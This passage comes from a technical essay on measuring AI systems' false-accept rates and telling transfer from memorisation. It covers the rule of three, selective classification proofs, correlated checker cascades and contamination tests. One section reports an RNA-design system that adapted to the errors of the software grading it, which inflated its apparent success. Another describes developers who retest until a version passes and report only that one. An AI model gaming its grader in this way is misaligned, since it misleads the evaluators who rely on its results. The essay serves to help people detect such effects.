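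That guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so an individual set can give a higher rate, as nearly half did in a typical experiment. It also assumes that the new identities come from the same population as those used for calibration. When Khazem calibrated on six categories of product and tested on six others, the false-accept rate ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times its intended level. With the recipe that treats pairs as independent, up to 100% of calibration sets missed the target after this change of category.

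The unit can also be ambiguous when a system answers the same question several times. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 language model from Anthropic, which reported that four of 328 held-out prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences.

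### Repeated attempts

A developer who can keep retesting will eventually get a test with no false accepts. A system with a false-accept rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing a 100-item test. If the developer tests five equally flawed versions, each on fresh items, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90%. The versions might differ only in the wording of a prompt. If the report mentions only the version that passed, readers can't tell that the others were tested.

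If the developer discloses the number of attempts, the evaluator can correct for them with a moderately larger test. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% over five attempts, the evaluator can allow about 1% for each. This changes the 3 in the rule of three to 4.6, so showing that α is below 1% takes about 460 items per attempt instead of 300. An outsider who doesn't know the number of attempts can't make this correction.

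Reusing the same items is worse, because if the developer fixes each false accept and runs the same 100 items again, the test will eventually show no false accepts, however the system behaves on other items. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so a clean record from before the last change is weak evidence by itself. They say the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time and see no failure.

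Similarly, related probes don't count as separate trials. If an expert spends an afternoon trying to get a bad item past a checker, adjusting each attempt based on the last, Kaur would count the whole afternoon as one trial. A hundred failed probes of this kind can be good evidence, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them.

Some systems also give different results on the same item. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how consistently language models refuse harmful requests when only the random seed and a randomness setting change. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a single run agreed with the majority verdict over 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. Even the majority verdict misses false accepts that occur in fewer than half of the runs. If a system accepts an item on one run in ten, a single run will usually reject it and so will a majority vote, but a user who submits it five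 times has a 41% chance of getting it accepted.

### Many domains at once, and rules without exceptions

A claim about every domain on a list requires enough testing in each one, even if the combined total contains no false accepts. To show with 95% confidence that α is below 1% in all of 20 domains, an evaluator needs about 600 items per domain, or 12,000 in all, with no false accepts. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) asked when this much testing is unavoidable. They considered an evaluator who wants to estimate a model's error rate to within ±ε in each of m environments (here called domains).

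If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to m/ε². They prove this with an extreme case in which each environment consists of a single question and the model's answers are like tosses of a slightly biased coin. Results for one question reveal nothing about the bias for the next, so the evaluator has to pay the full price every time. Estimating only the worst error rate is no cheaper, because the worst environment could be any of them. (Estimates are costlier than clean tests, which need a number of items proportional to 1/ε and not 1/ε². For ε = 1%, the difference is roughly a factor of 30.)

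Overlap between environments reduces the number of tests needed, because an evaluator can draw questions from one common pool and reweight the results for each environment, as in weighted conformal prediction. The size of the reduction depends on how well one pool can represent all the environments, which Wu and colleagues measure by the χ²-radius, V. For a fixed level of confidence, the number of tests grows in proportion to (1 + V) × log m / ε². For m environments with no questions in common, 1 + V equals m, so using a common pool doesn't reduce the number of tests. If each environment instead consists of half the questions in a shared pool, 1 + V is at most 2, however many environments there are. The factor log m remains in either case, because more environments mean more estimates that could be wrong.

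So 20 areas of law that share many questions may need far fewer tests than 20 unrelated subjects. But the weights again require knowing how common each question is in every environment, so the method can't help someone preparing for domains nobody has described yet.

Their most discouraging result concerns abilities that people think of as following a rule, such as addition, where the claim is that the model makes no errors, or at most some fixed number. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, and the model either handles all of them correctly or fails on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs somewhere among them. A million tests would hit the block less than 0.1% of the time. In the other 99.9% of cases, the evaluator can't tell a perfect model from one with 1,001 errors.

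Limiting the model's complexity doesn't rule out such exceptions, because a very simple program can fail on exactly one block by checking whether the input lies between two numbers. The theorem holds even if the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier results, and even if the number of tests exceeds the length of the model's full description. It covers simple logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect something similar for neural networks but don't prove it.

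This doesn't conflict with the rule of three. A million clean random tests show that errors affect at most about three inputs in a million, and 1,001 errors among 1.1 trillion inputs is a rate of about one in a billion. Testing can establish that false accepts are rare on inputs like those tested, but generally not that there are none, which matters if somebody might look for the exceptions.

Testing can support a claim of zero false accepts in special cases. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model computes some *parity function*, meaning that it reports whether an odd number of the bits in a certain subset equal 1, and the only doubt is whether it uses the right subset. Any wrong subset gives the wrong result on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would catch a faulty model 99.9% of the time. This is possible because the evaluator knows enough about how the model works to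 rule out rare errors before testing.

### Very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Civil aviation commonly requires that catastrophic failures of critical systems happen less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing would justify such a figure for software. They show that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Much the same calculation applies to test items. After 300 items without a false accept, the chance of at least one in the next 300 is about a half.

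Stronger prior beliefs would shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer who wants to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand must more or less believe the million-hour figure before the test starts. Evidence about how the developers built the system can support such a belief, but in their view not by enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Combining checkers is another way to try to reduce the testing needed, but it helps less when the checkers tend to fail on the same items. If two checkers each have a false-accept rate of 1% and fail independently, both will accept only one bad item in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini reject the assumption of independence for programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of the bad items, where each checker independently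 accepts 10%. Both then accept one bad item in 1,000, a tenfold improvement over a single checker instead of the hundredfold improvement expected if they failed independently across all items.

Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main message. They had meant only that each level of claim requires a certain amount of failure-free operation, and that readers could judge whether that much testing was feasible. Other writers had misread them as setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers had since made much longer tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides what counts as a correct result, can be trusted.

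The same shift happens with an automatic grader. An evaluator could run 300,000 items that a system should decline, see no false accepts, and calculate a bound of 0.001%. If the grader misses nine in ten false accepts at random, the correct bound is 0.01%. If the grader and the system share an error, such as relying on the same outdated rule, the grader will never flag the false accepts that error causes, and running more items won't help.

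## When zero false accepts can be reached without declining everything

A mathematical proof can show that a system that accepts some items has a false-accept rate of exactly zero, which testing can rarely show. But the proof has to assume something about the rule that determines the right answers. That assumption limits how much the system can accept, and the proof applies in a new domain only if the assumption is true there.

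### Accepting only where all remaining rules agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed a strategy in which the designer specifies a set of rules that might determine the right answers and assumes that one of them is true. Correctly labelled training items eliminate some of these rules. The system accepts a new item only if all the remaining rules give the same answer, so it doesn't use confidence scores. That answer must be right because the true rule is among those remaining.

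Suppose each item is a number, and its label is negative below some unknown cut-off and positive above it. The training items from 0 to 4 are negative, those from 6 to 8 are positive, and there are none in between, so the cut-off is between 4 and 6. Any cut-off in that range makes 3.5 negative and 6.5 positive, so the system accepts both. It declines 5, which would be positive with a cut-off of 4.5 and negative with a cut-off of 5.5.

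| New items | True rule | Coverage | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 3 to 7 | one cut-off | 50% | 0% |
| Between 4.5 and 5.5 | one cut-off | 0% | none accepted |
| Spread evenly over 7 to 11 | second cut-off at 9 | 100% | 50% |

In the first two rows, the system makes no errors wherever the new items fall, and only its coverage changes. The proof covers each item separately, so unlike conformal methods, it doesn't need the home and new items to be exchangeable.

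In the third row, items above 9 are negative again. Every rule the system considers labels them positive, so it accepts them all and its false-accept rate is 100%. The proof fails here because it requires a single cut-off. The agreement strategy has no separate check for items outside the training range, which would have flagged most of these.

No strategy that guarantees zero errors under the same assumption can accept more items. A system that accepted 5 and called it positive could be wrong, because the training data are also consistent with a true cut-off of 5.5.

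For new items from the same distribution as the training data, El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove a minimum coverage. With N possible rules (and at least as many possible items) and m training items, coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 rules, 1,000 training items and δ = 5%, the minimum coverage is about 93%. With a million rules, the formula gives a minimum above zero only with more than about 693,000 training items. A system that answers everything needs far less data to reach a low error rate, because the standard bound on its errors depends on ln N instead of N. With a million rules and 1,000 training items, that bound is about 1.7%. Going from a small error rate to a guaranteed zero can therefore take far more data, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, in the worst case, the formula can be improved only by constant factors.

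If the set of rules is infinite, there may be no minimum coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener give a deliberately awkward example in which the items are points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between the arcs. A new point always lies slightly closer to the gap than the chord between its neighbours in the training data, so some line that fits the training data will put it on the wrong side. The system therefore has to decline every new point, however much training data there is. If the items instead come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, coverage approaches 100% as the training data grows.

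For straight-line rules, the system can test a new item without listing the possible lines. It adds the item to the training data as a positive and checks whether a line can still separate the two classes, then repeats the check with the item as a negative. If a line can separate them both times, the system declines the item.

### Learners that must be right or say "I don't know"

Before El-Yaniv and Wiener's paper, Rivest and Sloan (1988) had already divided the goal into two requirements in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. A learning method is *reliable* if the program it produces outputs "yes" only for items that fit the concept and "no" only for items that don't. The program may also output "I don't know". A program that always does so is perfectly reliable, so the method must also be *useful*. For any ε and δ that the user chooses, it must, with probability at least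 1 − δ, produce a program that outputs "I don't know" for less than a fraction ε of items.

Reliability applies to every possible item, so it carries over to a new domain where the concept is the same, but usefulness applies only to items from the distribution the training examples came from.

Rivest and Sloan devised a way for a program to learn complicated concepts, such as who counts as a dependent for tax purposes. A teacher breaks the concept into simple parts, such as "child or parent of the taxpayer", and teaches them one at a time. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples. It uses an example to learn a later part only if all the formulas for each earlier part agree on that example. The finished program might output "I don't know" for a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, but it would never misclassify her. The method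 depends on a teacher who knows how to divide the concept and labels every part correctly.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, removed the requirement that items come from a fixed distribution. Their learner receives items one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. It can answer or say "I don't know", and in the second case it then sees the right answer. Two conditions must hold:

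- With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives is within ε of the truth.
- The total number of "I don't know" responses stays below a fixed limit, however many items arrive.

One example is a bar with n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there too. The learner must predict whether a given group will fight, without knowing who the two are. There are n(n − 1) possible pairs. The learner answers only when all the remaining pairs give the same prediction, so the outcome it sees after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one pair. With 20 customers, it says "I don't know" at most 379 times. A learner that only memorised the outcome for each group might say it 1,048,576 times, once for every possible group.

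The limit doesn't guarantee any coverage at the start of a new domain, where the learner might decline hundreds of items in a row. The learner also sees the right answer whenever it declines, so the domain is no longer held out after the first "I don't know".

For some simple concepts, the maximum number of declines is very large. Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 possible items is positive. A learner that isn't allowed any mistakes must decline each new item until it finds the positive one, which could take 1,048,575 declines. A learner allowed one mistake can call every item negative until it is wrong, after which it knows the answer for every item.

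Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, calculated this trade-off more generally. Their learner goes with the majority of the remaining rules when the minority is small and declines otherwise. A mistake eliminates the whole majority, which leaves few rules to choose between. With a million possible rules, a learner that isn't allowed any mistakes may have to decline 999,999 times. Allowing one mistake reduces the maximum to about 1,400, and allowing two, to about 300. With 20 mistakes allowed, the learner never has to decline.

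All these results assume that the true rule is one of those considered. If it isn't, Li and colleagues keep the limit on "I don't know" responses but no longer require the answers to be accurate. A learner that meets their definition would therefore eventually have to keep answering in a domain it had misunderstood.

### Errors limited in any domain, coverage only at home

A designer often has unlabelled items from a new domain before the system has to answer them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, used such items to limit errors in a new domain that can differ from the home domain in any way, provided that the same rule determines the labels in both. The rule must also come from a known class. Their procedure has three steps:

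1. Train a classifier on labelled home items.
2. Look for another rule in the class that gives the same answers as the classifier on the home items but different answers on more than a share ε of the new items.
3. Decline every item on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such rule remains.

In the cut-off example, suppose the classifier's cut-off is 5 and the new items are spread evenly over 3 to 7. Cut-offs just above 4 and just below 6 fit the home data equally well, but each disagrees with the classifier on a different quarter of the new items. After the system declines those items, its coverage is 50%, the same as with the agreement strategy. This method keeps errors rare but does not eliminate them. If only 1% of the new items were between 4 and 6 and ε were 2%, the procedure would accept everything, and up to 1% of the items could be wrong.

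With n labelled home items and n unlabelled new ones, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The system accepts and gets wrong at most 2ε\* of the new items, and declines at most ε\* of the home items, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is and equals 1 for a single cut-off. With a million items of each kind and δ = 5%, the limits are about 2.2% for errors and 1.1% for home items declined. The error limit is a share of all new items, not just the accepted ones, so if the system accepted only 5% of the new items, up to 43% of those answers could be wrong.

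The procedure can't guarantee any particular coverage in the new domain. Suppose all the new items lie between 4.5 and 5.5. A cut-off of 4.5 makes them all positive and a cut-off of 5.5 makes them all negative, and both fit the home data. Any answer the system gives is wrong under one of these two rules. If it accepts a share c of the items, it must get at least c/2 of all the items wrong under one of the rules. To guarantee errors on no more than 1% of all the items, it can accept at most 2% of them. More unlabelled items wouldn't help, since they don't show which rule is true.

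Goldwasser and colleagues can bound how much the system declines where the two domains overlap. If the system declines 1.1% of items in the home domain, then the declined items that are at most twice as common in the new domain as in the home domain make up at most 2.2% of the new domain. If the two domains have no items in common, the system could decline everything in the new one.

The unlabelled items are still essential for limiting errors. A classifier may be wrong on only one home item in a thousand, but a new domain might consist almost entirely of items like that one. Spammers could produce such a domain on purpose by repeating an image that a filter had missed. A system can detect this only if it sees the new items before deciding what to accept, because they may form an unusual cluster. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on handwritten lower-case letters and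 tested on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. The simplest version of their method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it declined were capitals.

### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, have the learner make one decision for the whole set of new items. It receives labelled home items and unlabelled new ones, and either accepts the new set and returns a classifier or refuses the set. Each of these conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

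- If the learner accepts, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of items from the new distribution.
- If the new items come from the same distribution as the home items, the learner accepts.

Only the second condition guarantees coverage, and it applies to a domain that isn't really new. So a learner could meet both conditions and still refuse every set that differed at all from the home data.

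Their algorithms can be more lenient than this. One uses the home data to estimate the true rule closely, then counts how many new items fall in the region where the label is still uncertain. In the cut-off example, this region runs from 4 to 6. This algorithm would accept a set spread over 6.5 to 7.5 but refuse one spread over 3 to 7, because half of its items fall in the uncertain region. The agreement strategy would have answered the other half correctly. Another algorithm compares the averages of the items' features, and of products of those features, between the home data and the new set, and refuses the new set if any average differs too much.

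The advantage of such an all-or-nothing decision is speed. Goldwasser and colleagues' procedure has to find a rule that disagrees with the classifier, which can take impractically long when items have many features. Klivans and colleagues give faster algorithms for several classes of rule, including straight boundaries and decision trees, when the home items follow certain standard distributions. The all-or-nothing decision is also slow for other classes, such as monotone functions, where switching a feature on never turns a positive item negative. Ordinary learning of monotone functions takes time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features, while any method that meets the two conditions above takes time exponential in the number of features.

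### Wrong labels and missing rules

The agreement strategy relies on every training label being correct. Suppose the true cut-off is 5.5 and someone adds a training item at 5.2 but mislabels it as positive. The system then places the cut-off between 4 and 5.2. For new items spread over 3 to 7, its coverage rises from 50% to 70%, but it wrongly labels everything between 5.2 and 5.5 as positive, so about 11% of its accepted answers are wrong. A mistake further from the cut-off, such as labelling an item at 2 as positive, would be easier to notice because no single cut-off would fit the data.

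Repeating measurements can reduce noise, but it takes a lot of data. Li and colleagues consider a learner estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. To be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, their algorithm outputs "I don't know" 738 times. Even then it has learned only a probability, so a prediction about any single toss can be wrong.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's later paper on noisy data, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore aims for something weaker than zero errors, a system that matches the best rule in its class on every item it accepts. If that rule is wrong on 3% of those items, so is the system. Goldwasser and colleagues show that noise also limits their guarantee. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of items in both domains, no method can guarantee that errors and declined home items together stay below roughly √η, which is on the order of 10% when η is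 1%.

The true rule may also be missing from the class, as it was when the new domain had a second cut-off at 9. Klivans and colleagues measure this problem by adding a rule's error rate in the home domain to its error rate in the new one. They call the smallest possible sum λ and show that no learner in their setting can guarantee an error rate much below it. Suppose half the home items are positive and all the new items are above 9. A cut-off below 9 gets every new item wrong, and a cut-off high enough to get every new item right gets every positive home item wrong. λ is therefore 50%, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

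The designer can guard against this by allowing more rules. If the class includes rules with a second cut-off, the label might change anywhere above 8, where the training data ends, so the system has to decline items there. This removes its false accepts above 9 and leaves its coverage between 3 and 7 at 50%.

But the designer can't know whether two cut-offs are enough. If the class allows any number of them, the label could change and change back between any two training items. The system would then have to decline every item it hadn't already seen. A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule but gives the system less reason to accept anything new. This is a serious problem for large neural networks, which can represent a vast range of rules.

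A practical substitute is to train several models and accept an answer only if they agree. But a few models are a small sample of the rules that fit the data, and models trained in similar ways may all make the same mistake. The repeated runs that Zheng and colleagues compared on tweets had this problem.

### Why adding checkers stops helping

Many systems built on language models return an answer only if a series of checkers all accept it. If each checker has a false-accept rate of 30% and they fail independently, five of them together accept only 0.24% of wrong answers. But checkers may share failures, like the separately written programs that Littlewood and Strigini discussed. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the consequences for a long series of checkers.

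For example, suppose a language model produces 100 wrong answers. Twenty contain an error that none of the checkers can detect, and each of the other 80 has a one-in-eight chance of getting past any given checker.

| Checkers | Wrong answers accepted by all | Number expected if checkers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 20 | under 0.001 |

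The first checker removes 70 wrong answers, the second removes about nine and the third removes one. Most of the wrong answers that reach the later checkers are ones that no checker can catch, which Han calls blind spots. The false-accept rate of the whole series can't fall below 20%, however many checkers the designer adds.

The benefit also declines even if every error can be detected, as long as some errors are harder to detect than others. Han models a case where half the answers are right, no checker rejects a right answer, and each checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. After ten checkers, 1.8% of the returned answers are wrong. A designer who assumed independence would expect 0.0006%.

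Real checkers also reject some right answers, and those losses add up across checkers. In another of Han's examples, each checker accepts an average of 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but some answers of each kind pass more easily than others. Han reports how reliable the returned answers are, and the coverage and false-accept rates below follow from the same assumptions.

| Checkers | False-accept rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk if independent |
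|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 12% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 25% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 38% | under 0.001% |

The false-accept rate keeps falling towards zero, but only because the series is getting closer to declining everything. After the fifth, each additional checker removes a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones, so the returned answers become less reliable. This happens when wrong answers that nearly always pass outnumber right answers that do.

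Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but cites evidence that models share blind spots. Ken Tsui found in 2025 that 14 openly available models missed 64.5% of their own errors on average, though they caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Guneet Kohli found in 2026 that nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

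A designer can estimate the correlation by running a checker twice on each of a sample of the system's own wrong answers. They have to be the system's own because a checker that catches other systems' errors may still miss the ones this system tends to make. Finding out whether the false-accept rate has a floor takes many more runs. In one of Han's simulations, the checker accepted the same 10% of wrong answers every time. In another, it accepted that 10% only 97% of the time. More checkers could eventually remove all the wrong answers in the second case but not in the first, yet the two cases looked almost identical after five verdicts per answer and became clearly different only after 50.

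Han recommends adding checkers that rely on something different, such as another model family, an outside source or a software tool, rather than adding similar ones. For a few kinds of claim, a bug-free tool can reduce the false-accept rate to zero. For example, if a system claims that 8,633 = 89 × 97, a program can multiply the two numbers and accept only correct products. It never has to decline a correct one, and it works equally well in any domain. But the program checks only the multiplication, so if the system copied the wrong number from the question, the product could be correct and the answer still wrong.

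## Telling transfer from memorised coverage

Anyone can see from a multiplication program's code why it works in any domain. Large neural networks are much harder to read, so evaluators have to infer from test results whether a system has learned a method that works on new material or has already seen the answers. Correct coverage in a held-out domain is *memorised coverage* if it comes from stored answers or near-copies of the test items, and *transfer* if neither can explain it.

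Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that part of a system may store answers, a method for finding answers, or both. Test results may not show which. Suppose the goal is a program that computes a function correctly for every input, but the test checks only 1,000. A lookup program that stores those 1,000 values and returns a wrong default for every other input would pass the test without meeting the goal.

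### Four systems in two domains

Suppose an evaluator writes four-option multiple-choice questions about legal deadlines, such as when a 30-day notice period that starts on 4 March will end. Contract law is the home domain and maritime law is held out, with 100 questions in each. In 30 of the maritime questions, a clause later in the text extends the period, so counting only the original days gives the wrong date.

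The evaluator tests four systems:

- The *lookup table* stores the answers to 90 of the contract questions and declines every question it hasn't stored.
- The *answerer* never declines. It learned enough contract law to get 80 questions right there, but it can only guess in maritime law.
- The *decliner* never answers.
- The *day counter* has learned to count days, and it declines most questions where something seems to change the period.

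| System | Contract law: correct coverage | Contract law: false-accept rate | Maritime law: coverage | Maritime law: correct coverage | Maritime law: false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answerer | 80% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Decliner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Day counter | 70% | 5% | 62% | 60% | 7% |

The lookup table has the best figures on both measures in contract law, but in maritime law it answers nothing, just like the decliner. Only the day counter combines substantial correct coverage with few false accepts in maritime law. Neither coverage nor the false-accept rate is enough to identify it, since the answerer has the highest coverage and the lookup table and decliner have the lowest false-accept rate. Correct coverage alone would favor a day counter that never declined, even though it would give 30 wrong answers in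 maritime law along with 70 right ones.

That combination is evidence of transfer if three premises hold:

1. The domain was truly held out, so the system had no stored answers to the maritime questions or to near-copies of them.
2. Chance and easy items cannot explain the correct coverage.
3. The questions the system should have declined were tempting enough to expose bluffing.

If all three are true, something the system learned elsewhere also works in maritime law. A system that gets 60 of 100 maritime questions right without stored answers, luck or giveaways can evidently answer maritime questions, whatever it does with the other 40. But the evaluator can't conclude that it can also tell which questions to decline unless those included tempting questions, which are likely to elicit a bluff.

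### Near-copies in a held-out domain

A held-out domain can contain reworded questions from a familiar one. Suppose 40 of the 100 maritime questions are contract questions with "buyer" changed to "charterer". The lookup table ignores party names when matching questions, so it finds all 40 answers and declines the other 60 questions. This gives it 40% coverage and no false accepts in a "held-out" domain, the same figures that a cautious day counter could produce.

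Scoring the two groups of questions separately shows the difference.

| System | Right answers on 40 near-copies | Right answers on 60 other questions | Correct coverage overall | Correct coverage without near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Cautious day counter | 16 | 24 | 40% | 40% |

In 2020, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel split the questions in popular question-answering tests by whether they had a near-duplicate in the training data. Many did, and models performed far worse on the rest. This method requires access to the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely give, and a rule for how similar two questions must be to count as near-duplicates.

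An evaluator without the training data can alter the questions instead. If the notice period in each near-copy changes from 30 days to 35, the right answer changes. A lookup table that checks the number of days finds no match and declines every question, so its coverage falls to zero. One that ignores the number returns 40 outdated dates. It would also get about 45 of the other 60 questions wrong if it had to guess, so its false-accept rate rises from 0% to 47% (40 of 85 wrong answers). The day counter's figures should barely change. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, did this with school mathematics problems, and models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed.

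A fall in accuracy doesn't prove memorisation, because the altered questions may be harder. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by making changes that don't affect the answer or the difficulty, such as adding an irrelevant sentence. They also need to compare results question by question. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses data from a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant context to benchmark items in 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks. The median change in the average score was under one percentage point because gains on some items offset losses on others, but the median item-level change was nearly seven points.

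Another remedy is to write new questions after the system's training has ended and compare its results on them with its results on similar older ones. If a system's correct coverage is 60% on older maritime questions and 45% on matched new ones, memory may account for the 15-point difference. The 45% figure is a better estimate of what it can do on material it wasn't trained on.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, show why the comparison group matters. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training corpus, the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on, and checked whether it continued them word for word. It reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the passages. For 5,000 matched passages from entries dated after its training data ended, the rate was about 1.84%.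 Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation would therefore be expected from ordinary predictability alone. With continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

New text can still contain older text that a model has already seen. To measure how much of *The Hunger Games* a model had memorised, Cooper and colleagues used a more recent novel in the same series as the comparison. They first had to remove that novel's repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. An evaluator who commissions new maritime questions could have the same problem if the writers adapt old exam papers.

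Some evaluators look for contamination by asking a model to recite the test questions, but this is a weak check. Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as the comparison. Only 12.3% of the text was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A model may therefore have memorised a test question that it would almost never recite. They also warn that a passage that fails their test may still be memorised, since another prompt might bring it out. An evaluator who wants to claim transfer is safer counting only results on new, matched questions than trying to prove that the old ones are uncontaminated.

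### Domains already in the pretraining data

Removing near-copies doesn't make a domain unfamiliar. For instance, an image benchmark may hold out sketches, but many classifiers now start from CLIP, a model trained to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. Those images include plenty of sketches.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used automatic classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions such as drawings. Renditions made up a much larger share of a web collection of the kind used to train image models than of ImageNet's training set. Earlier researchers had removed the images most similar to the test images from versions of this collection, but many renditions remained. Some test sets also mixed photographs and renditions. In several parts of DomainNet, including clip art and paintings, at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite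 domain. The paper concludes that earlier scores on such tests are very likely inflated.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tried to separate what models learned in pretraining from what they learned afterwards. Before any further training, they measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched its representation of the correct label. They then trained classifiers on the home domains and tested them on the held-out one. Accuracy was close to perfect on images with a high initial match and almost zero on some with a low one. Every method they tested did poorly on the low-match images, and the newest methods did no better there than older ones. On high-match images, some methods beat a model trained on the held-out domain.

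The researchers call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but their measurement doesn't fully justify these names. A low match may mean that CLIP never saw anything similar, or that it saw similar images and learned little from them. The image may also be hard to classify or badly labelled, in which case low accuracy is unsurprising. When Teterwak and colleagues looked for the most similar image in a large web collection, the degree of similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. Having seen a similar image evidently isn't enough for a model to classify a new one correctly.

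*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tests CLIP on 33 datasets that range from familiar to very unfamiliar, and also uses an "unlearning" technique to make CLIP forget some domains before the test. Researchers can then treat those domains as unseen, provided that the model has really forgotten them, which is probably about as hard to check as whether it memorised something in the first place.

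A language model that has read textbooks on maritime law may correctly answer maritime questions that nobody had written before. This counts as transfer because stored answers don't explain it, but the model may have learned nothing useful from the evaluator's questions on contract law, the home domain. The evaluator can check by testing the model on maritime law before and after training it on contract law. If its correct coverage rises from 55% to 60%, the contract training contributed at most five points.

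### Luck, giveaways and a friendly grader

A low false-accept rate limits how much of the correct coverage can be luck. A system that guesses among four options gets about three questions wrong for each one it gets right. The day counter gave only two wrong answers, so luck probably accounts for one or two of its 60 right ones. If it had given 30 wrong answers, about ten of the right ones could have been lucky guesses. With yes-or-no questions, each wrong guess comes with about one right guess, so two wrong answers would suggest about two lucky right ones.

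Easy items are a bigger threat, because a system can get them right through a shortcut without making errors that would reveal it. Suppose that in 50 of the maritime questions, only the correct option includes the year. A short script could pick the option with a year when there is exactly one, and decline otherwise. It would have 50% correct coverage and no false accepts without counting any days. The evaluator can detect this by running such scripts on the test and checking the day counter's results on the questions the scripts can't answer. If only ten of its 60 right answers are on those questions, the evidence for transfer is much weaker.

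Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, ran checks of this kind on their own system, which designs RNA molecules to fold into a target shape with crossing links. Nobody made the molecules, so software graded each design by predicting how it would fold. The system solved 43 of 60 targets according to the program it consulted while designing, but only one when three programs had to agree. On the same 43 targets, a program it had never consulted confirmed two of its designs, compared with 26 from a standard solver. The system had adapted to the errors of the program it consulted, which raised its apparent success rate from 2% to 72%.

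The two-sided audit tests separately whether the system can do something now and whether it couldn't before. Without the second test, an improvement might reflect only more lenient grading or a longer search. The software that checked the system's earlier designs certainly could never have approved a correct design for one of these targets, because it had no way to represent crossing links. The evidence that the earlier system couldn't produce such a design is weaker, since it rests on 60 unsuccessful attempts.

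Chen and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. An undirected search with a matched budget did as well as their system, and 84% of the main effect they measured came from targets that a random sequence already solved. They describe their system as a random search with a better test for success but no better guidance. Without these comparisons, the 43 successes would have looked like a new ability.

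### Questions that tempt a system to bluff

A system can easily keep its false-accept rate low if the questions it should decline are obviously strange. Suppose the 30 maritime questions that the day counter can't handle had been garbled text. A script that declines anything illegible would have had a false-accept rate of 0%, even though it has no way to judge which legible questions it can answer.

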